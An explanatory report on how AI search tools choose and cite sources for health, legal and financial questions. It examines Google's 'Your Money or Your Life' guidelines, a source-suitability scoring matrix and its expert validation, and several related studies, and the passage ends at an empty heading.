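# Source suitability in AI search answers to health, legal and finance questions

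## What "Your Money or Your Life" questions are and how AI search chooses its sources

AI search is web search in which a language model looks up pages, writes an answer in prose and cites some of those pages beside its sentences. ChatGPT's search mode and the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary results both work this way. Suppose a parent asks two such tools how to tell whether a toddler with a stomach bug is dehydrated. Both reply that a dry mouth, few wet nappies and crying without tears are warning signs, and that a very drowsy child needs a doctor at once. The wording is nearly the same, but one tool cites a government health agency and the other cites a personal wellness blog. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of citations in AI search, begins with a simpler version of this case, in which two answers may look identical but only one rests on a trustworthy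 source.

The parent whose answer came from the blog isn't harmed here, because the answer is right. But it would have looked the same if the blogger had been wrong. That doesn't matter for a question about washing jeans, but it matters a good deal for one about a sick child. Google calls topics of the second kind "Your Money or Your Life".

### How Google defines the category

The term "Your Money or Your Life", usually shortened to YMYL, comes from the manual for the contractors who grade Google's search results, widely known as the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. The edition of 11 September 2025, *General Guidelines* (Google, 2025), is 182 pages long, and *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) still described it as current in October 2026.

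Google classes a topic as "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) when content about it could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. This includes people affected by the reader's actions, such as a toddler. Some topics qualify because they are dangerous in themselves, such as self-harm or violent extremism. Others qualify because a mistake could cause harm, such as the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest, what to do in an earthquake, or who can vote.

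Google sorts the possible harms into four categories:

- health or safety
- financial security, meaning a person's ability to support themselves and their family
- government, civics and society, including elections and trust in public institutions
- a residual category for other topics that could hurt people or society

Legal questions have no category of their own. A tenant's question about an eviction notice would fall under financial security, civics or the residual category, depending on who classified it. It clearly meets the test of harm, since a tenant who misses a deadline can lose their home.

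Under that test, a topic is more likely to count as YMYL if a careful person would seek out experts to prevent harm and even small inaccuracies could cause it. It is less likely to count if most people would be content to ask their friends. Google treats this as a matter of degree. When to go to the emergency room is clearly YMYL, how often to replace a toothbrush is borderline, and how often to wash jeans is not YMYL. Google says many or most topics fall outside the category.

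Raters grade page quality on a scale from Lowest to Highest, and they hold pages on clear YMYL topics to a higher standard. On these topics, they look for accuracy and agreement with well-established expert consensus. They judge a site's reputation by what experts in the field think of it, whereas popularity might be enough for a hobby site. They give highly inexpert YMYL pages the Lowest grade. One of Google's examples compares two pages on the symptoms of dehydration. Google considers the page with no evidence of medical expertise untrustworthy and potentially harmful, and the page on an authoritative medical site very trustworthy.

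Rijo (2026), in *Explaining YMYL*, finds that version 4.1 of the guidelines, dated 29 March 2013, applied the label mainly to types of page, including those that collected identification numbers, took payments, provided medical, legal or financial information, or gave advice on major decisions such as buying a home. Rijo notes that, read literally, this covered most online shops. In July 2022 Google narrowed the concept to topics that need a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm, according to the change log in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). The 2025 edition then explicitly named elections and voting in the civics category. The move from pages to topics makes the concept usable for AI search, because a question typed into a chatbot has a topic before any page has been retrieved.

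### When a personal account is good enough

One might expect Google to tell its raters to mark down forums and personal posts on such topics. It does not. Raters have to ask what the page is for. A page that gives information or advice on a clear YMYL topic may need a high level of expertise behind it. But people who are ill or short of money also want to hear from others in the same position, and Google accepts that facts from experts may not meet that need. A first-hand account can earn a high grade provided it is trustworthy, safe and consistent with expert consensus. The guidelines contain several pairs of examples:

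| Topic | Personal experience will do | Needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep in late pregnancy | Arranging pillows to sleep in a safe position | Which sleep medicines are safe |
| Liver cancer | A forum thread on coping with treatment | Treatment options and life expectancy under each |
| Tax forms | A funny video about the misery of doing taxes | How to fill out the forms |
| Retirement saving | Reviews of a savings service by its users | How much to save and what to invest in |

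First-hand experience does not make up for factual errors. A heartfelt post about voting for the first time gets the lowest grade if it gives the wrong time or place for voting, because a reader who relies on it could lose the chance to vote.

Google even uses one such page, a question-and-answer page on how long most cancer patients live, as an example of its top grade. Non-experts wrote the answers, and many describe how long a relative survived after diagnosis. Google acknowledges that the topic is YMYL but says the page earns the grade because it offers experience, not medical advice.

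The distinction is narrow, since the table lists life expectancy under each treatment as a topic for experts. The thread deserves its grade because a visitor can see who is talking, but an AI answer can lose that context. If a model finds "my mother lived four years" in the thread and writes that patients typically live four years, it has turned one family's story into the kind of figure that Google reserves for experts.

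### What the grades do, and what they cover in AI Overviews

Google tells raters that no single rating can directly change where a page appears, and that it uses ratings to measure how well search is working and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results. In May 2026, Google's John Mueller repeated that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported.

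The ratings do have some influence. According to Rijo, Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in court that the company pools ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how well results satisfy searchers. Rijo also reports that court records show Google's systems learn partly from the ratings. Google's public documentation says that on YMYL topics its ranking gives "even more weight" to signs of experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Some version of the higher standard therefore reaches the ordinary results, though it is hard for an outsider to judge how strongly.

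Google wrote the guidelines to judge web pages and search results, and the 2025 edition makes only small changes to cover AI-written answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) describes a few new examples for rating features like AI Overviews. These seem to mirror the existing examples for featured snippets (extracts from a web page shown above the results) and knowledge panels (boxes of facts). Google called the edition a "minor update", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

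The guidelines have a general rule for blocks that show content directly on the results page. Raters grade how well the block meets the searcher's need, based largely on its text. Only the text counts if most people would not click through, but if some would, both the block and the linked page must be helpful to earn a high grade. In some tasks, raters also give a separate grade for page quality, which always applies to the linked page.

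An AI Overview fits the description of such a block. If raters treat it as one, the written standard for its text is high. Medical information has to represent established consensus to earn the grade "Highly Meets", and Google warns that a short answer to a YMYL question can mislead. But neither grade measures whether a given sentence matches the page cited beside it, a question that hardly arose when search results were lists of links.

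### From question to citation

An AI search tool typically gets from a question to a cited answer in four steps.

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries. The parent's question might become "dehydration signs toddler" and "toddler vomiting when to see doctor".
2. The search backend, the retrieval system that supplies pages to the model, looks the queries up in its index and returns a ranked set of pages or extracts.
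3. The model writes an answer from that text, usually blending in what it learned in training.
4. The model, or software around it, attaches citations to particular sentences.

An unsuitable source can come in at any of these steps. If the model words its query as "natural ways to rehydrate a toddler", blogs and shops are more likely to appear in the results. The backend can return only what its index holds, and if it ranks pages by how closely they match the query, it may put a chatty blog post above a dry official leaflet. Other companies' backends need not apply the extra weighting that Google uses for YMYL topics. The model then picks from the results, and if most of them are blogs, it may pick one even if it chooses carefully.

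The last step has its own kind of failure, in which a model writes a sentence from memory and the software then finds a page to cite for it. The citation shows the reader where a similar claim appears on the web, but the model did not use that page to produce the answer.

Seo and colleagues describe the division of labour between backend and model as opaque. Someone who finds a wellness blog cited under a medical answer can therefore see that the process went wrong, but can't tell from the answer alone which step failed.

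### Suitability, quality, fidelity and truth

The parent's two answers were equally true but differed in *source suitability*, which is how far one can rely on a type of source for a given subject. Seo and colleagues give the example of a personal blog, which may be acceptable for an everyday cooking question but inappropriate for a medical one.

*Page quality* is a property of the individual page. A health agency is a suitable type of source for the parent's question, but its leaflet is a poor page if it has not been revised in fifteen years and medical advice has changed since. Google tells raters to check pages on government and university sites for harm, as they would any other page.

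*Fidelity* is how accurately a sentence in the answer reflects the page cited for it. Suppose the leaflet is up to date and recommends an amount of rehydration fluid for children over two, but the model cites it and leaves out the age. The source is suitable and the page is good, yet the parent of a one-year-old gets advice that the agency never gave. Seo and colleagues identify the loss of a critical qualifier as one of the distortions that a simple check of "supported" or "not supported" tends to miss.

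Finally, fidelity to a source does not guarantee *truth*. One of Google's examples of harmfully misleading content is the claim that lemons cure cancer. If a model accurately repeats that claim from a page that makes it, the answer is faithful to the page but false. A model can also give a correct answer from memory while citing a page that never mentions the point.

A good page does not make up for a bad answer either. In Google's example, someone searches for the number of octaves on a guitar, and the result block gives the number for a piano and links to a helpful page about pianos. Raters should give the page a medium-to-high quality grade but fail the block.

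### Six types of source

To judge suitability one needs a list of types. Seo and colleagues sort web sources into six:

- official institutions, such as health agencies, regulators and courts
- research papers
- news
- wikis and forums
- blogs and social media
- companies

The Source Suitability Matrix is a table of scores for each source type in each of ten subject domains. Google's YMYL classification is cited as one of its foundations.

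Google instructs raters that the type of a page does not determine its grade, because forums, shops and news sites all contain pages of the highest and the lowest quality. It applies this rule a little less firmly when it grades usefulness. For the search "allergy symptoms", it gives a low mark to a news article about falling leaves, partly because a medical resource would be more helpful. People judge by type of source mostly because they lack the time to inspect each page. A rater opens one page and researches who is behind it. A researcher with hundreds of thousands of citations to score cannot do that for each one, and a worried parent glancing at a link probably will not. Both rely on the type of source instead, which is a crude substitute because a paediatrician's careful blog and an anonymous wellness blog get the same score.

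## Expert judgement: scoring source types by subject domain

The Source Suitability Matrix has sixty cells, one for each combination of ten subject domains and six source types. Seo and colleagues gave each cell a score from 1 to 5 in advance, then used the table to score every citation. A 5 means suitable, 4 adequate, 3 borderline, 2 inadequate and 1 unsuitable. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a suitability failure, so a borderline source passes.

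### The scores

The ten domains are medicine and health, law, finance, education, science, code and data, technical subjects, social and professional life, shopping and travel, and everyday matters. Seo and colleagues treat the first three as YMYL. These are five of the ten rows:

| Subject domain | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
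| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Some of the columns are broader or narrower than their names suggest. "Official" includes universities, professional associations and accredited nonprofits as well as governments. "Research" includes only peer-reviewed papers, not preprints or working papers. A news article must have a named author and a date. Wikipedia and Reddit are in the same column. "Company" covers every private firm and any organisation without accreditation, so a law firm's guide to eviction is in the same column as a drug maker's product page.

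According to Seo and colleagues, only official and research sources get a 5 in the three YMYL domains. In medicine and law, forums and blogs get a 1 because nobody has verified what they publish. In programming, forums get a 5 because programmers treat them as the authority. No score falls below 3 for shopping and everyday topics, where a poor source does less damage.

### Why the low scores are low

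Nine cells in the five rows above count as failures. Seo and colleagues give a short reason for each:

| Domain and source type | Score | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, wiki or forum | 1 | High risk of misinformation from anonymous contributors with no clinical accountability |
| Medicine, blog or social media | 1 | Individuals routinely spread unverified claims without editorial or clinical oversight |
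| Medicine, company | 2 | Firms have legal duties of disclosure, but commercial incentives bias their health claims |
| Law, wiki or forum | 1 | Non-lawyers may apply the wrong jurisdiction's rules or misread precedent |
| Law, blog or social media | 1 | Authors may have no licence to practise and no liability for malpractice |
| Law, company | 2 | Firms have professional accountability but also want clients |
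| Finance, wiki or forum | 2 | Informed analysis sits alongside speculative advice |
| Finance, blog or social media | 2 | Quality varies widely, and authors have no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in the client's interest) |
| Code and data, blog or social media | 2 | Old or untested code may introduce bugs |

Forum scores range from 1 in medicine and law to 5 in programming, the widest range of any source type. Seo and colleagues say that developer communities such as Stack Overflow offer peer-tested solutions for specific software versions. A reader can also run the code and often see within minutes whether it works. A parent can't test advice about a dehydrated toddler that way, and a tenant who follows a forum post written for another country may learn only in court that it doesn't apply. Finance forums score 2. Seo and colleagues consider them mostly inappropriate but allow that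 some of the analysis is informed. Scores of 1 and 2 both count as failures, so the extra point doesn't change the failure rate.

Company pages score 2 in medicine, which is a fail, and 3 in finance, which is a pass. The reasons given for the two scores are hard to tell apart, because companies in both domains have disclosure duties and something to sell. Seo and colleagues mention annual reports and prospectuses as examples of regulated financial documents, and these may account for the higher score. A bank's page is also the natural place to look up its overdraft fee. But most of what a bank publishes isn't a prospectus, and its article on whether to take out a loan also gets a 3.

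A few scores reflect usefulness more than reliability. Seo and colleagues give research papers on everyday topics a 3, below the 4 for blogs, because they consider the papers reliable but often too technical for a casual question. In programming, they give a company's manual for its own software a 3 and a forum answer about the same software a 5, reasoning that the manual may not apply to other products.

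The strict scores for medicine also fit poorly with Google's guidelines, which accept the forum thread on coping with liver cancer treatment. The matrix gives that thread a 1 because there is no separate row for people asking about experience.

### The CRAAP test

Besides Google's YMYL category, the matrix draws on the CRAAP test, a set of questions that librarians teach students to ask about a source. Blakeslee (2004), in *The CRAAP Test*, set out the acronym, which stands for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The version in Meriam Library's *Evaluating Information* (2010), a handout from California State University, Chico, includes these questions:

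- **Currency:** When did the information appear, has anyone revised it, and does the topic need recent information?
- **Relevance:** Does it answer the question, and is it at the right level for the reader?
- **Authority:** Who is the author or publisher, and what qualifies them to write on the topic?
- **Accuracy:** Does evidence support it, has anyone reviewed it, and can the reader confirm it elsewhere?
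- **Purpose:** Does it exist to inform, teach, sell, entertain or persuade?

A student asks these questions about one page at a time. Most of them can't be answered for a whole type of source. "Government websites", as a category, have no publication date, and a blog may or may not cite evidence. The matrix mainly reflects authority, though its lower scores for companies also reflect purpose to some extent. A health agency's outdated leaflet would score badly on currency, but it gets a 5 in the matrix.

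Seo and colleagues score purpose more directly in a separate table, which compares the kind of answer a question calls for with the page's purpose. A promotional page gets a 1 in this table if the question calls for a fact, so it can fail the purpose score even if it passes on suitability.

They criticise the CRAAP test and similar methods for treating quality as a fixed property of a page, when the same source may suit one question and not another. This seems a little unfair to the librarians, because Meriam Library tells students that different criteria will matter more or less depending on their needs, and relevance is one of the test's headings. But the matrix does turn that advice into numbers, by giving the same type of source different scores in different subjects.

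LOEX's *Fertilizing the Framework with CRAAP* (2026), the description of a talk at a library-instruction conference that May, recommends treating the CRAAP test as a set of guiding questions instead of a binary checklist. A lookup table with a pass mark is close to such a checklist.

*Rethinking Authority and Bias* raises a different objection. Methods that value authority and objectivity can imply that only traditional scholarly sources are acceptable, which may shut out groups that scholarship has historically excluded, such as Indigenous and disabled communities. This objection applies directly to the medical row, where a disabled person's blog about living with a condition gets a 1, however much the author knows about it. The objection is weaker for a question about drug doses, where the reader needs clinical expertise.

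### From a page to a score

To score a citation, Seo and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the text and address of the cited page. The model assigned the page one subject domain and one source type, and the score is the entry in the matching cell:

suitability of a citation = M(domain of the cited page, type of the cited page)

Here M is the matrix. A medical page on a personal blog gives M(medicine, blog) = 1. For a whole answer, Seo and colleagues calculate two figures:

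mean suitability = sum of the scores ÷ number of citations

suitability failure rate = number of citations that score 1 or 2 ÷ number of citations

They also record whether an answer has at least one failing citation, since one may be enough to mislead a reader.

One of their examples comes from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that supplied the questions for the study. Someone had asked for the lower and upper bounds on the price of VIX futures. The VIX is an index of how much traders expect the US stock market to swing, and the futures are contracts on its later value. Outside the bounds, a trader could in theory make a riskless profit. Models from five companies cited these sources:

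| Provider | Citations | Official or research | Blogs | Company pages | Mean suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 4.08 |
| xAI | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Perplexity | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |

Most of these means come directly from the scores in the finance row. Perplexity's three blogs score 2 each, so its mean is 2.00. xAI's five company pages score 3 each, so its mean is 3.00. OpenAI's two official or research pages score 5 each and its one company page scores 3, so its mean is (5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 3 = 4.33.

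The same calculation does not reproduce Anthropic's figure. If all thirteen pages counted as finance, the ten official or research pages would contribute 50 points and the three blogs 6, for a mean of 56 ÷ 13 = 4.31. The paper reports 4.08, which corresponds to a total of 53. GPT-4o-mini probably assigned some of the pages to another domain, though this is an inference. Research papers score 4 under code and data, which includes data analysis, so three mathematical papers with that label would account for the three-point difference exactly. Averaging separate means for Anthropic's two models could also produce 4.08 if the citations were split between them in a particular way.

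The choice of summary figure also changes the ranking in this example. Anthropic's sources have a much higher mean suitability than xAI's but also a higher failure rate, because three of Anthropic's thirteen citations (23%) are blogs, while none of xAI's five company pages fail. Someone who wanted to understand the theory of VIX futures would probably prefer ten official or research pages and three blogs to five company pages. The failure rate doesn't reflect this because it counts the ten good sources and the company pages equally, as passes.

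### What 100 experts agreed on

Seo and colleagues tested their scores on a panel of 100 people, ten for each domain. The panelists were professionals or researchers in the field for the seven domains from medicine to technical subjects, and graduate-level researchers for the other three. Each person rated the reliability of the six source types in one domain on a scale of 1 to 5, so every combination of source type and domain received ten ratings.

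Within each YMYL domain, the ten experts largely agreed with one another. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.980 in medicine, 0.983 in law and 0.973 in finance. It was lowest for everyday topics, at 0.895. The experts also came close to the scores that Seo and colleagues had chosen:

| Domain | Agreement among experts | Correlation with the matrix | Average gap from the matrix, in points |
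|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.35 |
| Law | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.35 |
| Finance | 0.973 | 0.969 | 0.27 |
| Code and data | 0.908 | 0.913 | 0.35 |
| Everyday | 0.895 | 0.778 | 0.27 |

The experts' consensus differed from the matrix by less than two points in all sixty cells. This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than the research team's own opinion. A different team of specialists would probably have produced a similar table, at least for medicine and law.

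The agreement figures are somewhat higher than they would be for individual experts, because they measure the reliability of the average of ten ratings, and averaging smooths out differences between people. The standard formula for a single rater gives about 0.83 for medicine and 0.46 for everyday topics. So one doctor's ratings would predict another's fairly well, and much better than one person's view of lifestyle blogs would predict another person's.

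Because the gaps are averages across a whole row, they don't rule out disagreement around the pass mark in individual cells. In finance, a gap of 0.27 points per cell adds up to about 1.6 points across the row. If much of that fell on company pages, the experts' average for them could be nearer to 2 than to 3.

A more basic limit is that the experts rated categories by name and were not asked to open pages, check claims or count errors. Their ratings therefore measure *presumed credibility*, which rests on general assumptions about a source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting sources, distinguishes this from *reputed credibility*, which rests on reports from third parties.

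Ten doctors who all believed that health blogs were full of mistakes would agree almost perfectly, whether or not the belief was true. They are probably right about blogs in general, given what they see in their work. But their agreement doesn't show that a citation with a score of 1 is more likely to contain an error than one with a 3, or how much more likely. Testing that would require specialists to check the claims in a sample of pages from each cell. The pages would have to be ones that AI search tools actually cite, since a search backend may select blogs that are better or worse than most.

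The check may also not have been fully independent. The paper presents the matrix as the team's own design, which the panel then validated, but the notes to the released data describe it as derived from the panel's ratings. If the ratings helped to set the scores, their agreement is less impressive.

The labels are another source of error. A mislabelled page is scored using the panel's judgement of a different combination of source type and subject domain, although this does not always change the score. Seo and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's choices with those of three human annotators on 200 pages for each task. The model matched the human consensus on 83.5% of subject domains and 83% of source types. The samples deliberately included many rare categories, so these rates may not hold for the full dataset.

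Under the paper's definitions, a corporate blog is a company page, but in one of its examples a fitness app's blog post about exercising after giving blood is labelled "blog". In medicine, this error lowers the score from 2 to 1, and the citation fails either way. For a bank's blog post about mortgages, the same error would turn a pass into a failure.

### When the page and the question are about different things

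In the formula, Seo and colleagues look up the score by the subject domain of the cited page, not of the question. This can hide the kind of mismatch that the matrix is supposed to catch.

In the example of the parent with the sick toddler, an AI tool might cite a thread from a parenting forum. The citation gets a 1 and fails if GPT-4o-mini classifies the thread as medical, but gets a 3 and passes if the model classifies it as parenting, which falls under social and professional life. A cooking blog with a recipe for a rehydration drink could get a 4, since everyday topics include cooking. The parent's question is medical in all of these cases, and the risk to the parent is the same.

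Tax can also count as either law or finance. In one of the paper's examples, a question on the personal finance site is about a notice from the US tax authority, and Perplexity's model cites the authority's own page. The page has the label "law", but this doesn't affect its score because official sources get a 5 in both rows. A page from a tax-advice company, however, would fail as law and pass as finance.

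The released data also show the opposite problem. One question is whether it is a problem for students to see faculty members undressed in a university gym. That is mostly a matter of etiquette, but the answers cite pages that fall in many different parts of the matrix. A college's locker-room rules count as medical. A law firm's page, cited for a remark about private changing stalls, scores 2 and counts as a failure in a high-stakes domain. Two models cite the same blog post by an academic, at addresses that differ only by a final slash. One copy is labelled "social" and scores 3, while the other is labelled "everyday" and scores 4.

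Perplexity's Sonar model cites several official pages about the privacy of student records in its answer to the same question. The pages get a 5, although the records law has little to do with undressing in a gym. A student using the CRAAP test would probably have rejected them on the relevance criterion.

This affects how to read any failure rate for YMYL domains, including the higher one the team found in its benchmark of ten AI models. Such a rate covers pages *about* medicine, law and finance. Some of those pages appeared in answers to harmless questions, and some answers to medical questions drew on pages that the rate leaves out. Seo and colleagues could have also labelled the subject of each question and used the lower of the two scores. That would have caught the parenting forum, but it would also have penalised some good pages.

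### How the authors answer the charge of subjectivity

Seo and colleagues concede that people designed the scores without basing them on error data, and that reasonable experts might score some cells differently. They suggest using a panel of 20 to 50 experts for each domain and showing the spread of opinion in each cell of the matrix. This would help readers see which scores are contentious, but a larger panel would still be rating category names.

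Their main defence is that the ranking of the AI models stays much the same when the scores change by a point. They measure this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, and they report values of at least 0.82 in five of seven variants. But these variants change the pass marks, not the scores in individual cells, and one of the seven is the original setting compared with itself. Only two variants change the pass mark for suitability. Tau for the models is 0.82 when scores of 3 also count as failures, and 0.73 when only scores of 1 do.

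The ranking of question categories, such as science or business, is much less stable, with tau falling to 0.20 and 0.07 in the same two variants. The pass mark therefore strongly affects which categories appear to have the worst citations. These rankings seem to be based on citations that fail on suitability, fidelity and purpose together. Such citations are rare, so the rankings may be more volatile than one based on suitability alone.

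Moving the pass mark is roughly like changing every cell's score by the same amount. It doesn't show what would happen if experts changed their minds about one cell, which Seo and colleagues concede could happen. In the VIX example, lowering the score for company pages in finance from 3 to 2 would raise xAI's failure rate from 0% to 100%, with no change to the five pages or the answers.

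## Scoring individual pages and publishers

The matrix may give a teaching hospital's YouTube video about dehydration in toddlers the same score, 1, as an anonymous wellness vlogger's video on the subject. Seo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that "blog or social media" means content published by an individual, and listed youtube.com among the addresses that suggest it. But they also told the model to consider the page's text, and content a teaching hospital publishes in its own name can count as official. The hospital's video therefore gets a 5 if the model relies on the channel name and a 1 if it relies on the address. Of the model's five labelling tasks, source type had the lowest agreement with human annotators.

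AI search tools often cite YouTube for health questions, so how it is scored matters. The alternative to scoring the whole site is to score each page or the organisation behind it.

### SourceBench

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, had a language model mark cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight metrics:

| Metric | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | Fully answers the question | Has nothing to do with it |
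| Factual accuracy | Claims cite primary sources | Claims are false or dangerous |
| Objectivity | Neutral tone, no single agenda | Propaganda or manipulation |
| Freshness | Current enough for the question | So old that it misleads |
| Author accountability | Named author with credentials a reader can check | Invented or missing author |
| Ownership accountability | Open about owner and funding | Hidden owner |
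| Domain authority | Site with a long-standing reputation | Known scam or disinformation site |
| Layout clarity | Easy to read | Adverts or pop-ups block the text |

The overall score is a weighted average out of 100, in which the first three metrics count one and a half times as much as the others.

The 100 test questions came from five existing collections and covered shopping, fact-checking, debates, multi-step lookups and everyday queries from Quora. Jin and colleagues ran them through eight language models with web search, three AI search tools and Google's ordinary search, which yielded 3,996 sources. GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89.1. Grok 4.1 Fast came second with 83.4, and the other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, with Google's top five results in seventh place. GPT-5's lead came from accuracy, objectivity and accountability. It scored slightly below Google on relevance.

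The order of those ten systems probably means little. The marking model's worked examples and its accuracy test both came from the same 45 pages, graded by hand by two graduate students, which tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Jin and colleagues say its marks stayed within half a point of the students' on every metric, but their figures show larger average gaps for relevance (0.56), ownership (0.54) and freshness (0.91). One author is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third.

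To compare the search tool's contribution with the model's, Jin and colleagues paired two versions of the DeepSeek model, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, with both Gensee and Tavily, the lowest-ranked tool. They conclude that the simpler model with the better tool beat the reasoning model with the worse one. However, the totals they report for this experiment don't match the formula behind their main results. That formula gives the two combinations 85.4 and 85.6, effectively a tie. It gives the simpler model with Tavily only 79.0, so the choice of tool did matter when the model did not reason. Page scores, like type scores, therefore partly reflect the search tool.

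SourceBench has weaknesses for YMYL questions. It uses the same rubric for a laptop review and a page about drug doses, and it lets strong marks make up for a weak one. A page with a dangerous false claim could get a 1 for factual accuracy and a 5 for everything else, and still score 87 overall, higher than the average for every system except GPT-5. The accuracy mark also depends heavily on citations, since a plausible page without links to evidence gets a 3 even if everything on it is true.

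### Authority signals on health pages

Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, designed a scheme for health pages only. It groups eleven signals under four questions:

- Who wrote the page? The signals are a named author and professional credentials.
- Who published it? Jacques and colleagues sort publishers into eight kinds, such as hospitals, government bodies and commercial health sites.
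- How was it vetted? They look for references, a statement of medical review and a recent date.
- How does AI find it? This covers measures from search marketing, such as a site's "domain authority" score from the company Moz, and labels in the page's code that help software to read it.

The scheme profiles each page without giving it a total score or pass mark. In January 2026, Jacques and colleagues put 100 consumer health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, each in a new chat with a request for linked sources. They coded the 615 usable sources mainly with software running on Anthropic's Claude.

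They report that 75.7% of the sources came from established institutions, but they count Wikipedia as one. It was the most cited site, with 10.7% of citations, and its pages would score 1 on the matrix. Hospitals, government bodies, professional associations and journals, the four groups closest to the matrix's official and research types, supplied about 64%.

The signals often point in the opposite direction from the type of publisher:

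| Publisher | Share of sources | Pages that state a medical review | Pages dated 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 30.6% | 49.5% | 41.0% |
| Government | 19.3% | 13.4% | 50.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% | 71.1% | 18.4% |
| Small practices and clinics | 11.9% | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% | 11.4% | 2.9% |

Scoring pages higher for stating that they were medically reviewed would put commercial sites such as Healthline and WebMD well above government agencies and journals. Journals don't need such a statement, because reviewers check papers before publication. Rewarding references would favour Wikipedia over hospitals, since every cited Wikipedia page had references but 13.3% of cited hospital pages did. Rewarding recent dates would favour a local dentist's website over a journal.

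Jacques and colleagues suggest that commercial sites display these signals to make up for a lack of institutional standing, and that this may influence which pages AI tools retrieve. That is plausible, but they looked only at pages that ChatGPT cited. If the pages it did not cite were just as likely to carry a medical review statement, the statement would make no difference to selection.

Their publisher groups are also uneven. The commercial group includes the MSD Manuals, a long-established medical reference, alongside the makers of Listerine and Tylenol. In doubtful cases, they used the Moz score, a measure of a site's prominence, to separate commercial sites from small practices.

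### Vetting the publisher

The address of a platform such as YouTube doesn't show who posted a video. Social media companies faced this problem before AI search did. In March 2021 the National Academy of Medicine, a US advisory body, began a project to help platforms identify credible health sources. The resulting paper, *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, sets out three principles: a credible source should be science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. This means following the best available evidence, limiting the influence of money and ideology, and being open about conflicts of interest and mistakes.

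The National Academy of Medicine designed its principles for judging sources, such as an organisation with a channel, rather than individual posts. The principles initially covered only US government bodies and nonprofits with established vetting or accreditation. This made the task manageable because platforms could rely on existing checks, but it left out every independent doctor. The academy's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media Phase 2* then considered companies, unaccredited nonprofits and individuals.

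YouTube has used the principles to decide which channels are labeled as health sources and shown in a separate row of health results. Under such a system, the hospital's video would get credit for coming from the hospital. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2022) reports that Google and YouTube supported both phases of the work, so the company that applies the standard also helped pay for it. The National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information on Digital Platforms* notes that the World Health Organization has encouraged the standard's use worldwide.

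A credible channel can still post a bad video. The academy accepts that platforms may need to assess content as well. *Development of Principles for Health-Related Information on Social Media* offers a tool for rating individual posts. Raters check whether the authors state their credentials and disclose sponsorship, and whether the advice falls within their qualifications. A dermatologist's video on rehydrating toddlers might pass a check on the channel but fail this last test.

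### What the JAMA and DISCERN criteria measure

Medical studies of chatbots often report scores on two older instruments, the JAMA benchmarks and DISCERN, which can look like ratings of source quality. The JAMA benchmarks, named after the medical journal that published them, cover authorship, attribution, currency and disclosure. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Principles for Health-Related Information* explains that DISCERN was made for written information about treatment choices. Its questions about sources cover whether readers can tell which ones the text used and how old the information is.

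When researchers apply these criteria to a chatbot's answer, they measure how openly it discloses its sources. If an answer about a dehydrated toddler linked to a wellness blog and gave the post's date, it would score well on attribution and currency. Neither instrument assesses whether the blog is a suitable source for the question.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, applied the JAMA criteria to the cited pages. They added two criteria from HONcode, a code of conduct for health websites: whether the page has medical authority, and whether it presents itself as a supplement to a doctor's care. They compared the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews with the top five ordinary search results for about 3,100 health questions.

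The ordinary results did better on four of the six criteria and about equally well on the other two. The differences were small, and the largest was 0.19 standard deviations, for authority. The authority score partly reflects the type of publisher rather than the individual page, because it automatically gives credit to government and academic publishers.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which rated whole websites, reached the opposite conclusion. It found the sites cited in AI Overviews more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their own study differed in using medical questions and in scoring pages, not just domains. Either difference could explain the conflict.

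Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether pages with higher HONcode and JAMA scores went with better answers, as judged against criteria that doctors had written. The correlation was 0.10 for HONcode and −0.05 for JAMA, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. The researchers suggest that consumer health sites and blogs often name their authors, which may have no bearing on whether the content is true.

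### Pages written by machines

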